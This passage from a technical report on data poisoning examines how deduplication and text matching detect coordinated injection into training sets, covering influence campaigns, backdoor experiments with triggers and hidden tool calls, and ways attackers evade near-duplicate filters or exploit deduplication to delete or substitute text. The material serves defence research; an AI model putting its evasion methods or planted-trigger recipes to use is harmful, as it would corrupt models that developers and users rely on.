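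Timing can help distinguish coordinated injection from ordinary copying. Licences and popular code snippets spread over years, so a sudden burst of copies is unusual for them. Such bursts are normal for news. In NEWS-COPY, a reprinted article appeared 6.3 times on average and never more than 200 times, all within a narrow period. A defender should compare a burst with what is usual for that kind of text, and check whether the copies name an agency or another common source.

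The content matters most when the other signs are ambiguous. An attacker needs every planted text to carry the same message or trigger, so it helps to separate what stays the same across a group from what varies. A group deserves a closer look if the introductions, names and anecdotes all differ but every text makes the same unusual claim about one company, or every program contains the same unsafe call. The parking pages would meet this test too, so it also matters whether they all come from the parking company's own site.

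Combining the signs works better than relying on any one of them. Suppose a search flags 1,000 groups, one of which is an injection, and each of three signs (many unrelated accounts, an unusual burst, and a shared odd claim) is present in 80% of injections and 5% of honest groups. If the signs are independent, requiring at least two of them leaves about seven honest groups and keeps the injection about 90% of the time. These rates are invented, and the signs are not fully independent, since a news agency story produces both a burst and many sites. For groups like that, someone has to read the text and find out where it came from.

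## What has text matching found in real influence campaigns?

Influence campaigns are the closest thing to coordinated injection that researchers have measured outside experiments. In these campaigns, one organiser publishes the same message through many outlets or accounts that look independent. Most organisers want to reach human readers, and their texts count as data poisoning only if the organisers also meant to change what a model learns. But crawlers collect the texts either way, and the campaigns give some idea of how similar coordinated texts are in practice.

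### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed a group of pro-Russian websites now known as the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual language model, puts the network at over 190 sites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials instead of writing their own articles.

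The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this a likely underestimate. Pulse Z cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, which found about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in a later month.

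According to a passage from the American Sunlight Project in Glasswings' *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* (2025), one click could automatically translate an article and share it with dozens of other sites. Nobody seems to have published similarity scores for the articles. If most of the copies are translations, a MinHash index would find few of them, but it would have a better chance of matching an English Pravda page with an English original elsewhere.

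Some of this material has reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted roughly 40,000 archived pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. Developers also filter what they take from Common Crawl. TildeOpen's developers excluded the whole network by web address, without comparing any text.

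DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned such material. For several operations, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | about 40,000 pages by November 2025 | no test possible, as most articles appeared after the model's training data ends |
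| An article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | at least 17 captures in 2023 | almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | no |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | pages without the article text | no |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, spread through Glassbridge sites | pages with the text | almost word for word |

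The Glassbridge news pages failed because they load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, so a failed test doesn't prove that the text was absent. The model's ability to reproduce the RT article also doesn't show that its answers about Ukraine changed.

DFRLab's evidence on Pravda supports only the claim that the pages are in an archive many developers draw from, which is narrower than its statement that training data "has already been compromised". It is not known whether any model was trained on the pages or changed as a result.

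Wikipedia is another possible route into training sets. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in several language editions. Text matching would probably miss claims that spread this way, because editors usually reword what they cite.

### Training data or live search?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states as fact that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) says more cautiously that the material may later enter training data or come up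 through search. DFRLab treats the NewsGuard result as evidence about live search, where a chatbot looks up web pages while answering.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a smaller audit. They sent 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. According to UTS (2025), only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics with so little reliable material that a chatbot cites whatever exists.

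The two audits used different questions, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't show that either is wrong. Neither audit separated false claims learned in training from those found through web search. A better test would ask the same models the same questions with search on and off. If the false claims disappear with search off, they probably came from search, and removing near-copies from the training data would not have prevented them.

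### Chinese state news in an open training set

The evidence for Chinese state media is much stronger. China's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took about 423,000 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and another 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl.

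They broke every document into five-word shingles and counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2, a far more lenient threshold than deduplication uses. Two documents of equal length match if they share a fifth of their shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.11. The low threshold allows for the advertisements and unrelated articles that surround copied text on a web page. A page that contains an entire script can be up to 25 times as long as the script and still match, because their cosine similarity is roughly the square root of the script's share of the page.

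Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check this threshold. Of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either of one text from the other or of both from a common source. The second assistant judged that 94.8% did.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. When Waight and colleagues compared CulturaX with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of documents matched.

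Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Blocking official domains, as TildeOpen's developers did with Pravda, would therefore have left most of this text in place. Waight and colleagues think much of the overlap comes from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, rather than from whole reprinted articles.

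These documents remained in CulturaX even though its makers had already removed duplicates. Most share only passages with the state articles. An index with 14 bands of 8 hashes would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of proposing a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.11 as a candidate. Waight and colleagues could use such a low threshold because they already had the scripts to search for. Investigators of other countries' media may soon be able to run similar searches with *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state-media articles.

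### Did the state articles change any models?

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and reported much higher rates on his site, solomonmg.

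Official slogans appear in so many places that a model could learn them without being trained on any particular news article, so Waight and colleagues also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles. The models reproduced some of those too.

The researchers also trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 additional documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

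This shows that such articles can change a model. It probably overstates their effect on commercial models, because the articles came at the end of Llama's training, and later training data tends to influence a model more. Nobody compared models trained on CulturaX with and without the 3.1 million matched documents, which would directly test the effect of removing them.

Commercial models do favour China more when prompted in Chinese, as expected. Nine research assistants compared answers by GPT-3.5 and judged the one prompted in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China. Scripted news could explain this, but Chinese writing about China may also be more favourable in general. Waight and colleagues also believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, in which case it isn't poisoning.

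### Copying, rewording and translation

Waight and colleagues looked for shared wording, which leaves out anyone who rewords or translates a message. Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking information manipulation*, developed a method at VIGINUM that covers all three techniques in short social media posts. For each pair of posts, it works like this:

1. Compute the edit similarity of the two posts, character by character. If it is above 0.69, the pair is a copy.
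2. Otherwise, compare the posts' meaning using an embedding model trained on 16 languages. The distance is the angle between the two embeddings divided by π. If it is above the threshold, the posts don't match.
3. If the meanings are close enough, check the languages. Two posts in one language are a rewording, and two posts in different languages are a translation.

The researchers tested the method on 12,000 pairs of messages. They started with 300 real messages and used ChatGPT to make slightly altered copies and rewordings, and DeepL to translate them. The test set had 3,000 pairs of each of these three kinds and 3,000 pairs of unrelated messages. At a meaning threshold of 0.33, the method correctly classified over 98% of the translations and unrelated pairs, and over 93% of the copies and rewordings. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using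 the same pairs. The unrelated pairs were also random messages from one collection, which are easier to tell apart than two posts by strangers who happen to make the same point.

They also tried the sequence-matching ratio from Python's difflib for the first step. It was about as accurate as counting edits, but it took seven and a half hours to compare 1,000 messages with each other, while counting edits took under three minutes.

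A test on a real campaign used posts from accounts that Twitter had deleted in 2021 for promoting the Venezuelan government's narratives. Removing retweets and very short posts left 21,071 posts from 239 accounts. The test compared posts only between different accounts, with the meaning threshold lowered to 0.2 to avoid false matches. The method linked 2,159 posts from 177 accounts. The matches included 9,381 copies, 1,047 rewordings and 7,887 translations, so about 43% were across languages.

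The matches also separated two groups of accounts. One group of 17 copied and translated posts defending Alex Saab, a businessman with ties to Venezuela's government. The other group, of 152, copied and reworded posts about Mexican politicians, drinks and a television series. An earlier investigation had found the same two groups by looking at the accounts' hashtags and the users they mentioned. Richard and colleagues studied social media and did not examine whether the posts had reached a training set or changed a model.

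### Poison Fountain

Nobody seems to have shown that text from Poison Fountain, the open attempt to feed poisoned text to crawlers, has entered a training set, let alone changed a model. There also appear to be no published figures on how similar its texts are to each other. Since the project is public, a developer might be able to collect samples, measure their similarity and search for more, much as Waight and colleagues did with the scripts.

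### Which campaigns does text matching find?

Text matching mostly finds the campaigns that copied, so such cases don't show that coordinated texts are usually near-identical. Suppose half of all campaigns copy their text and half reword it, and a search detects 90% of those that copy but only 10% of those that reword. Nine out of ten of the campaigns it finds will have copied, though only half of all campaigns did.

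The Venezuelan accounts are less affected by this problem because Twitter had already identified them and reported automated posting and hashtag amplification. Once retweets were removed, only about 10% of their remaining posts matched a post from another account, even counting rewordings and translations. That figure may miss some rewordings because the threshold for similar meaning was strict. It also comes from a single operation in 2021, before language models made rewording easy.

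Matching by meaning also pairs texts that aren't copies. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) used this method and found a corresponding Telegram message for 55.6% of 1.6 million paragraphs from Russian websites. Many of those pairs may only cover the same events, so the figure isn't an estimate of copying. A fairer estimate would start with campaigns that investigators had identified from other evidence, such as leaked instructions or shared payment records, and measure how similar their texts were.

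## Does removing near-copies stop a poisoning attack?

Text matching can find campaigns that reuse text, but deleting the copies protects a model only if the attack depended on them. Some attacks repeat a few texts many times, while others work with a few hundred texts that share almost no wording. Nobody seems to have planted near-copies in a training set, removed them with a standard deduplication tool, trained a model on the rest and measured how much of the attack's effect remained. Existing experiments each cover only some of these steps.

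### What repetition adds

A model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that appears several times in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from the text a model processes while answering, cites other 2022 research that found memorization grew with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 would then add about as much memorization as going from one to 10. The paper also credits Lee and colleagues with showing that removing repeated passages reduces word-for-word memorization about tenfold.

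Removing copies should therefore work well against an attacker who wants a model to repeat particular words, such as a slogan. Most attackers want the model to learn something less specific, such as a link between a trigger and a behaviour, and a model can learn that from differently worded texts. Repetition may also matter less for such goals. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with company preferences, the lowest dose repeated each planted exchange a hundredth as often as the highest, yet it produced almost 60% of the shift. But each exchange still appeared about 260 times at the lowest dose, so we can't tell from the experiment what would happen if a filter left only one copy of each.

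*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively deduplicated collections still contain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), documents with the same meaning but different wording have increasingly similar effects on training as models become more capable. That paper is about wasted training data, but if the same holds for poison, an attacker's paraphrases would reinforce each other more in larger models, while a filter that compares wording would still miss them.

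### Copies with a few words changed

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measured how much inexact copies add to memorization. The researchers were studying copyright traps, unusual passages that an author hides in a text to find out later whether a model was trained on it. A trap has to occur many times for the model to memorize it, and deduplication may remove the repeats, so the researchers varied the copies slightly, as an attacker might.

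The researchers generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each passage into a book, using a different book for each passage. In some versions the ten copies were identical, and in others nine of the ten each had some tokens replaced at random positions. The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books and tested whether its predictions could distinguish the 100 passages from 100 similar, unseen ones. The score is the chance that the test rates a passage from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

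| Copies of each passage | Tokens replaced per edited copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.59 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 10 | none | 0.90 |

Increasing the number of exact copies from one to ten raised the score by 0.31. Copies with four tokens replaced produced 90% of that gain, and copies with 32 replaced produced 29%. *Merlin*, citing the same line of research, puts an inexact copy's contribution at about 0.8 of an exact copy's. At that rate, 250 inexact copies would contribute as much to memorization as 200 exact ones.

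Replacing four tokens in each copy of a passage is enough to defeat some common filters. When Shilov and colleagues spread the replacements evenly, the copies shared no run of 50 tokens, the minimum that Lee and colleagues' repeated-passage search requires. Two such copies differ in about eight tokens, which gives them a calculated Jaccard similarity of about 0.41 on five-token shingles. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.8, even if a program compares the passages without the surrounding books.

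The same two copies have a sequence-matching ratio of about 0.92, so a defender who extracted the passages and compared them this way would easily find them. This method is far too slow for every passage in a web-scale collection, but feasible for a small fine-tuning set or for passages that already look suspicious. Shilov and colleagues' conclusion that no deduplication process is likely to remove such copies is therefore too strong.

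The experiment measured memory for the wording of a passage. Backdoors and changed opinions may depend on repetition differently.

### How few poison samples are enough?

Some attacks need only a small number of documents, which need not be copies. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents through the data at random to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets.

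The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poison documents and at none with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

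The required number varies with the model, the behaviour and the training method.

| Source | Training | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | a small adapter added to an existing model | 10 | 25 |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned to answer in German after a trigger | not given | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | new models, gibberish after a trigger | 100 | 250 |
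| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to make a hidden tool call | fewer than 750 | about 1,000 in many runs |

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attack's success rate rose from 1.7% with 10 poison samples to 100% with 25, based on one run for each number of samples. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data across 161 runs and found that the number of poison samples mattered, but their share of the data did not. A working backdoor needed about 750 poison samples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on each run's random starting conditions.

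A threshold of this kind makes partial filtering unreliable. For the GPT-3.5 experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, with n as the size of the fine-tuning set and β as the number of poison samples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a training set of 10,000 records, the curve gives nearly 100% success with 80 poison samples. Removing half of them would lower success only to 88%, while removing 70 would lower it to 5%. A filter could therefore catch many of the poison samples and barely weaken the attack. The defender can't know in advance whether a filter will remove enough, partly because the number of samples an attack needs depends on training settings. In a set of 1,000 records, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) sixteenfold raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

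### Would deduplication find the 250 documents?

Souly and colleagues did not test deduplication. They list filtering data before training among the defences that future research should explore. But the way they built the documents gives a good idea of what a filter would find. Each document has three parts:

1. the opening of an ordinary document, cut off at a random point within the first 1,000 characters
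2. the trigger
3. between 400 and 900 tokens of gibberish, each picked at random from the whole vocabulary of a tokenizer (a program that splits text into tokens)

Two such documents have almost nothing in common except the trigger. Their openings come from unrelated texts, and with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, two stretches of 650 random tokens would share only about two by chance and almost never a run of five. Their Jaccard similarity on five-word shingles would be close to zero, far below any sensible threshold, so neither MinHash nor a pairwise comparison would link them. Keep-one and remove-all would both leave all 250 documents in place. This is inferred from the recipe, not tested.

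A search for repeated passages might match poison documents with the clean documents they copy from, but not with each other. Each poison document opens with text copied from a real document. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says this document comes from the training data. If the original is still in the data, the opening occurs twice. About four fifths of the openings would be longer than 50 tokens, or roughly 200 characters, so Lee and colleagues' method would flag them. If the filter then cut the repeated opening, the trigger and the gibberish would remain.

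Random tokens are easy to recognise even without duplicate detection, so an attacker would have to write more natural text to get past quality filters. Anthropic says that an attacker who was sure of getting one poisoned page into a dataset could make that page bigger. Tools that compare whole documents would not detect text repeated within the page, but a search using a suffix array would.

### How far the 250-document result extends

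Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic describes it as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study did not involve stealing data or reading a system's memory, and that its largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The paper concludes that the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

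Later training may also remove the behaviour that poisoned data introduced. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour, the backdoor became much weaker. With 100 or more examples, its success rate fell below 30%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder goal, which was to make a trigger cause an AI agent to take an action the attacker chose, even after extensive clean training. A language model wrote the poison documents on many topics and in many styles. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents left a backdoor that worked on 1.4% of test prompts when the agent had 32 attempts at each. About 500,000 documents, with the same random seed, raised this to 20%.

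For this behaviour, ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues' 250 had very little effect, so an attacker had good reason to plant far more. Planting more documents should give a defender more to find, but Hu and colleagues deliberately varied theirs. They did not report how similar the documents were or whether a deduplication tool would remove any. They argue that filtering is difficult because it would have to catch nearly all of the poison.

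### An attack rebuilt almost without near-copies

The most direct test of whether an attack needs near-copies comes from research on code assistants. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extends TrojanPuzzle, an attack in which the model learns to copy a word from a trigger elsewhere in the file into the unsafe code. One version of the extended attack works the same way. In another, the model learns to convert the trigger word into a different word, so the trigger and the unsafe code need not share a word.

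For each type of unsafe code, the researchers chose 40 real files and made many slightly different poisoned copies of each. The set used to test code scanners had 70 poisoned copies per file, or 2,800 in all, according to the conference version of the paper (Rubel et al., 2025). The researchers acknowledge that removing near-duplicates would mitigate this attack.

With the word-copying attack, the researchers poisoned either 2% or 0.2% of the training data. At 2%, the model suggested unsafe file access in 66% of its completions after the trigger. At 0.2%, this fell to 13%, about the same as without the trigger. Unsafe password hashing fell from 68% to 32%. A filter that kept only one copy from each group of 70 would reduce the poison by much more than this tenfold drop, so the attack would probably fail for file access and might fail for hashing too.

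Rubel and colleagues then rebuilt the poison to avoid near-copies. They took the relevant functions out of the 40 base files and inserted each into many unrelated files, keeping the amount of poison the same. They tested both versions on a 350-million-parameter model, generated ten completions for each prompt, and counted the share that contained the unsafe code.

| Attack | Unsafe code | With near-copies | Almost without |
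|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a word | file access | 66% | 64% |
| Copies a word | password hashing | 68% | 54% |
| Converts a word | file access | 64% | 46% |
| Converts a word | loading of untrusted data | 41% | 22% |
| Converts a word | weak encryption | 57% | 57% |
| Converts a word | skipped certificate check | 17% | 7% |

The average success rate across the six attacks fell from 52% to 42%. Without the trigger, it was between 0% and 9% in both versions. Four of the attacks still worked well, but the two that converted a word to target data loading and certificate checks became too weak to count as successful. The researchers suspect that part of the decline came from inserting functions into unrelated files and had nothing to do with near-copies. These insertions produce odd combinations of code, which may make the poison less effective.

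The researchers did not run a deduplication tool on either version. They assumed that the rebuilt files contained almost no near-copies, which is reasonable if a filter compares whole files. But the inserted functions came from only 40 base files. If each base file supplied one function, that function would appear in about 70 of the new files with only small changes. A search for shared passages might well find these repeats, especially if the functions are long. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can work without near-copies of whole files, though it may still need repeated code.

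Copies may still help some attacks. Rubel and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with a more elaborate attack, in which the trigger indicates which words the model should pick from the surrounding code. The attack worked best when they made many poison samples from each base file instead of using a different file for each sample.

### Duplicates in a retrieval store

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also tested duplicate removal directly, on a store of reference material that a model searches while answering. The researchers planted pairs of images and texts in the store so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer to a particular question. Five malicious pairs among 481,782 were enough for a success rate of up to 98%.

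Removing exact copies of images weakened one of the two attacks tested. In that attack, called dirty-label, the text does not fit the image, and removing copies left only a single entry. It did not work against the clean-label attack, in which text and image match and a program adjusts the image so that the search will find it, because those images are not exact copies of each other.

The comparison between a retrieval store and a training set is limited because a single entry in a retrieval store can mislead the model if the search returns it, without the model having to learn from repeated exposure. In both cases, though, matching rules affect an attacker's choices. A filter for exact duplicates affects only an attacker who reuses the same item, and Liu and colleagues had another attack that didn't reuse items.

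### Keep one copy or remove them all?

How much poison survives also depends on what the defender does with a cluster of near-copies. The table compares the two policies for several attacks. The figures are calculated assuming a filter that compares whole documents and links every near-copy.

| Planted material | Number planted | Left by keep-one | Left by remove-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page in 250 near-identical copies | 250 | 1 | 0 |
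| TrojanPuzzle, 16 copies of each of 10 files | 160 | 10 | 0 |
| Rubel and colleagues' original poison, 70 copies of each of 40 files | 2,800 | up to 40 | 0 |
| Rubel and colleagues' rebuilt poison | about 2,800 | almost all | almost all |
| Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Keep-one preserves one full example of every payload. For TrojanPuzzle, ten poisoned files would remain, each built from a different base file and probably with a different word in place of the concealed one. Keep-one would probably weaken TrojanPuzzle a great deal, because ten samples were too few in the adapter experiment and a model would have little material to learn the substitution from. But the attacker can compensate by writing more templates. An attacker who needs 250 surviving documents has to produce 250 that don't match each other, which is more work than copying one page 250 times,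 but a language model can do most of it.

Keeping one file from each cluster may not always preserve a poisoned one. An attacker who edits public code starts from a real file, and if the original is in the training data, it belongs to the same cluster as the poisoned copies. A filter that picks at random would then have a one in 17 chance of keeping the original from a TrojanPuzzle cluster.

After removing near-copies, some developers repeat surviving documents in training, which could undo part of the benefit. The *FineWeb2* (2025) pipeline for multilingual web text keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies and records the cluster's original size. It then uses those sizes to select documents to show the model more often, a step called rehydration. Depending on how the scheme weights large clusters, the model could see a page more often because an attacker had posted it 250 times,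 even though only one copy survived deduplication.

Remove-all eliminates the payload if the filter finds every copy, but it also deletes the legitimate originals, along with every licence, press release and agency story that appears more than once. In the Somali web collection described in *SomaliWeb v1*, keep-one removed about 114,000 of 1.08 million pages. Remove-all would have deleted all 196,575 pages in clusters, or 18% of the collection. The deleted pages could include some of the better ones, since people tend to copy text they find useful.

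For most data, it makes sense to keep one copy from each cluster of near-duplicates and to remove the whole cluster only when there are other reasons to suspect it, such as many unrelated accounts posting the same odd claim within a week. Even then, an honest original with a known source can stay.

### Attacks that exploit deduplication

An attacker who knows that a dataset uses a remove-all policy can exploit it to remove other people's text, because posting a near-copy of a document is enough to get both versions deleted. A company could remove unfavourable reviews this way, with one post for each. The attacker doesn't need to plant any false claims, and the copy looks like ordinary plagiarism.

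Keeping one copy from each group of near-duplicates prevents complete deletion but allows substitution. Suppose an attacker copies a useful page, changes one sentence and posts the result. If the filter picks at random, the altered version replaces the original half the time. With nine altered copies, one of them replaces the original nine times out of ten. A rule that favours the newest version, such as the one in the Olmo 3 pipeline, makes substitution easier because the attacker only has to get the altered page crawled last. Choosing the earliest version, or the one from the most trusted site, would make substitution harder.

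An attacker could also exploit pipelines that link matching pairs into chains by writing a series of intermediate texts that connects two unrelated, legitimate documents. Keep-one would then delete at least one of them, and remove-all would delete both. Rechecking each pair within a cluster, as the Olmo 3 pipeline does for its smaller clusters, should prevent this.

Debenedetti and colleagues have shown that deduplication can also reveal whose text is in a training set. Suppose someone already has a copy of a private letter and wants to know whether a model's developer has it too. They make ten versions, replacing a different random tenth of the words in each, and get them into the training data. As with edited copies of a template, each version has a sequence-matching ratio of 0.90 with the letter but about 0.81 with any other version.

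With a threshold of 0.85, the versions match the letter but not one another. If the letter is in the data, it links them into one cluster, and remove-all deletes them all. If the letter is absent, all ten versions stay. The person can then test whether the model has memorized the planted versions, much as Shilov and colleagues tested for their traps. If it hasn't, the letter was probably in the data. Under keep-one, a single version or the letter itself remains, so the signal is similar but weaker.

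This test would be unreliable for a single letter, because models memorize only some of their training data and the versions might never reach the training set. It is more informative if the person can repeat it with several documents from the same source. Developers who handle private records can reduce the risk by deduplicating them separately from text that outsiders can submit, so that neither set affects what is removed from the other.

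## Which injected texts escape, and what can still detect them?

Keep-one and remove-all apply only to copies that a search has found, so an attacker has reason to make planted texts harder to match. But the texts still have to influence the model in the same way, and a defender can look for whatever they share for that purpose.

| What the attacker does | What the texts still share | What may find them |
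|---|---|---|
| Pads each copy or makes small edits | most of their wording | a similarity model trained on edited text, or a search for shared passages |
| Has a language model rewrite each copy | the message | comparison by meaning |
| Puts one fragment into otherwise different texts | a few words or a sentence | a count of short runs that recur across texts |
| Plants texts that look unrelated but affect the model alike | nothing a reader would notice | tests on the dataset as a whole, on gradients or on the trained model |

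### Padding and small edits

The untested suggestion by Aghakhani and colleagues that random comment lines would hide TrojanPuzzle's poison files is probably right for filters that compare whole files. Two identical 400-word files drop to a sequence-matching ratio of 0.8 once each contains 100 random words of its own. But the code between the comments doesn't change, so a defender could delete comment lines before comparing the files, or search for the passages they share. (The docstrings would have to stay in the comparison, since TrojanPuzzle hides its poison there.)

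MinHash also works poorly on text with scattered typos, since each one changes several shingles. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023) describes a small neural network trained at Google to tolerate such edits. It reads characters instead of words and produces an embedding of 256 numbers for each chunk of 512 characters. The researchers altered web text in many languages by inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping characters, words and sentences, then trained the network to give similar embeddings to versions of the same text but not to different texts. A defender can average the chunk embeddings to compare whole texts, or compare single chunks to find a shared part.

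| Test | RETSim, whole texts | RETSim, chunks | MinHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the original of an altered Wikipedia text, average of 41 languages | 97.7% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Agreement with the human grouping of newspaper reprints (100 is perfect) | 70.4 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Telling duplicate scholarly articles from others (F1 score, 1 is perfect) | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.921 |

The Wikipedia result probably exaggerates RETSim's advantage. The test used the same four kinds of edits that RETSim was trained on, and MinHash had only ten hash functions, too few to pick out the closest of several similar texts. On the newspaper reprints, the gap is about five points, and the embedding model that Silcock and colleagues trained on reprints scored higher than both, at 91.5.

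Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to coordinated injection, using 5,252 emails from 196 spam campaigns that had got past a classifier and that Gmail users had reported. The spammers had used lookalike letters, invisible characters and random words from other languages. RETSim's grouping scored 74.7 for agreement with human reviewers, against 57.1 for SimHash. The researchers didn't run MinHash on these emails.

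On a 32-core processor, RETSim handled 270 Wikipedia texts a second, compared with 12,544 for MinHash. A high-end graphics processor raised RETSim's speed to 8,069 texts a second. At that rate, a billion such texts would take about a day and a half, not counting the search for matches. RETSim's accuracy starts to fall noticeably once edits affect around 40% of a text, and a thorough rewrite changes more than that.

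### Rewriting by a language model

If a language model has rewritten every copy, the texts may have little in common except their message. The method VIGINUM's researchers used on social media posts can still match them by meaning. Such matches are weaker evidence of a common origin, so the defender has to rely more on who posted the texts and when.

Defenders can use rewriting too. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to get cleaner training text, and Graf and colleagues measured how much planted material survives the rephrasing. They split pages into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia.

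| Planted material | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers from a jailbreak attack | 70.0% |
| The trigger string of the same attack | 6.7% |
| False or biased claims in ordinary prose | 65.3% |
| Random Unicode bytes | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore destroys most triggers but leaves most claims in place. If only 6.7% of documents keep their trigger, an attacker who needs 250 working documents would have to get about 3,700 into the set. Someone spreading an opinion loses only about a third of the planted texts, and the rest may be harder to match because the defender's model has reworded them. It therefore makes sense to search for copies before rewriting. In this test, Graf and colleagues checked the rewritten text but did not train a model on it.

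### A fragment in otherwise different texts

*PoisonedParrot* describes a copyright attack that can work even though the planted texts share little wording. A language model writes each text around only a few words of a copyrighted passage. A model trained on these texts can then produce something close to the passage, even though its developer never trained it on the passage itself. This could give the attacker grounds to sue.

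The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on about 40,000 samples of 32 words each, taken from books, with poison making up 2% of the data (about 800 samples). They then gave the model the first quarter of the target passage and compared the closest of its 10,000 attempts with the rest. The poison worked about as well as 30 to 40 exact copies of the passage, so an attacker avoiding exact copies needed at least 20 times as many texts.

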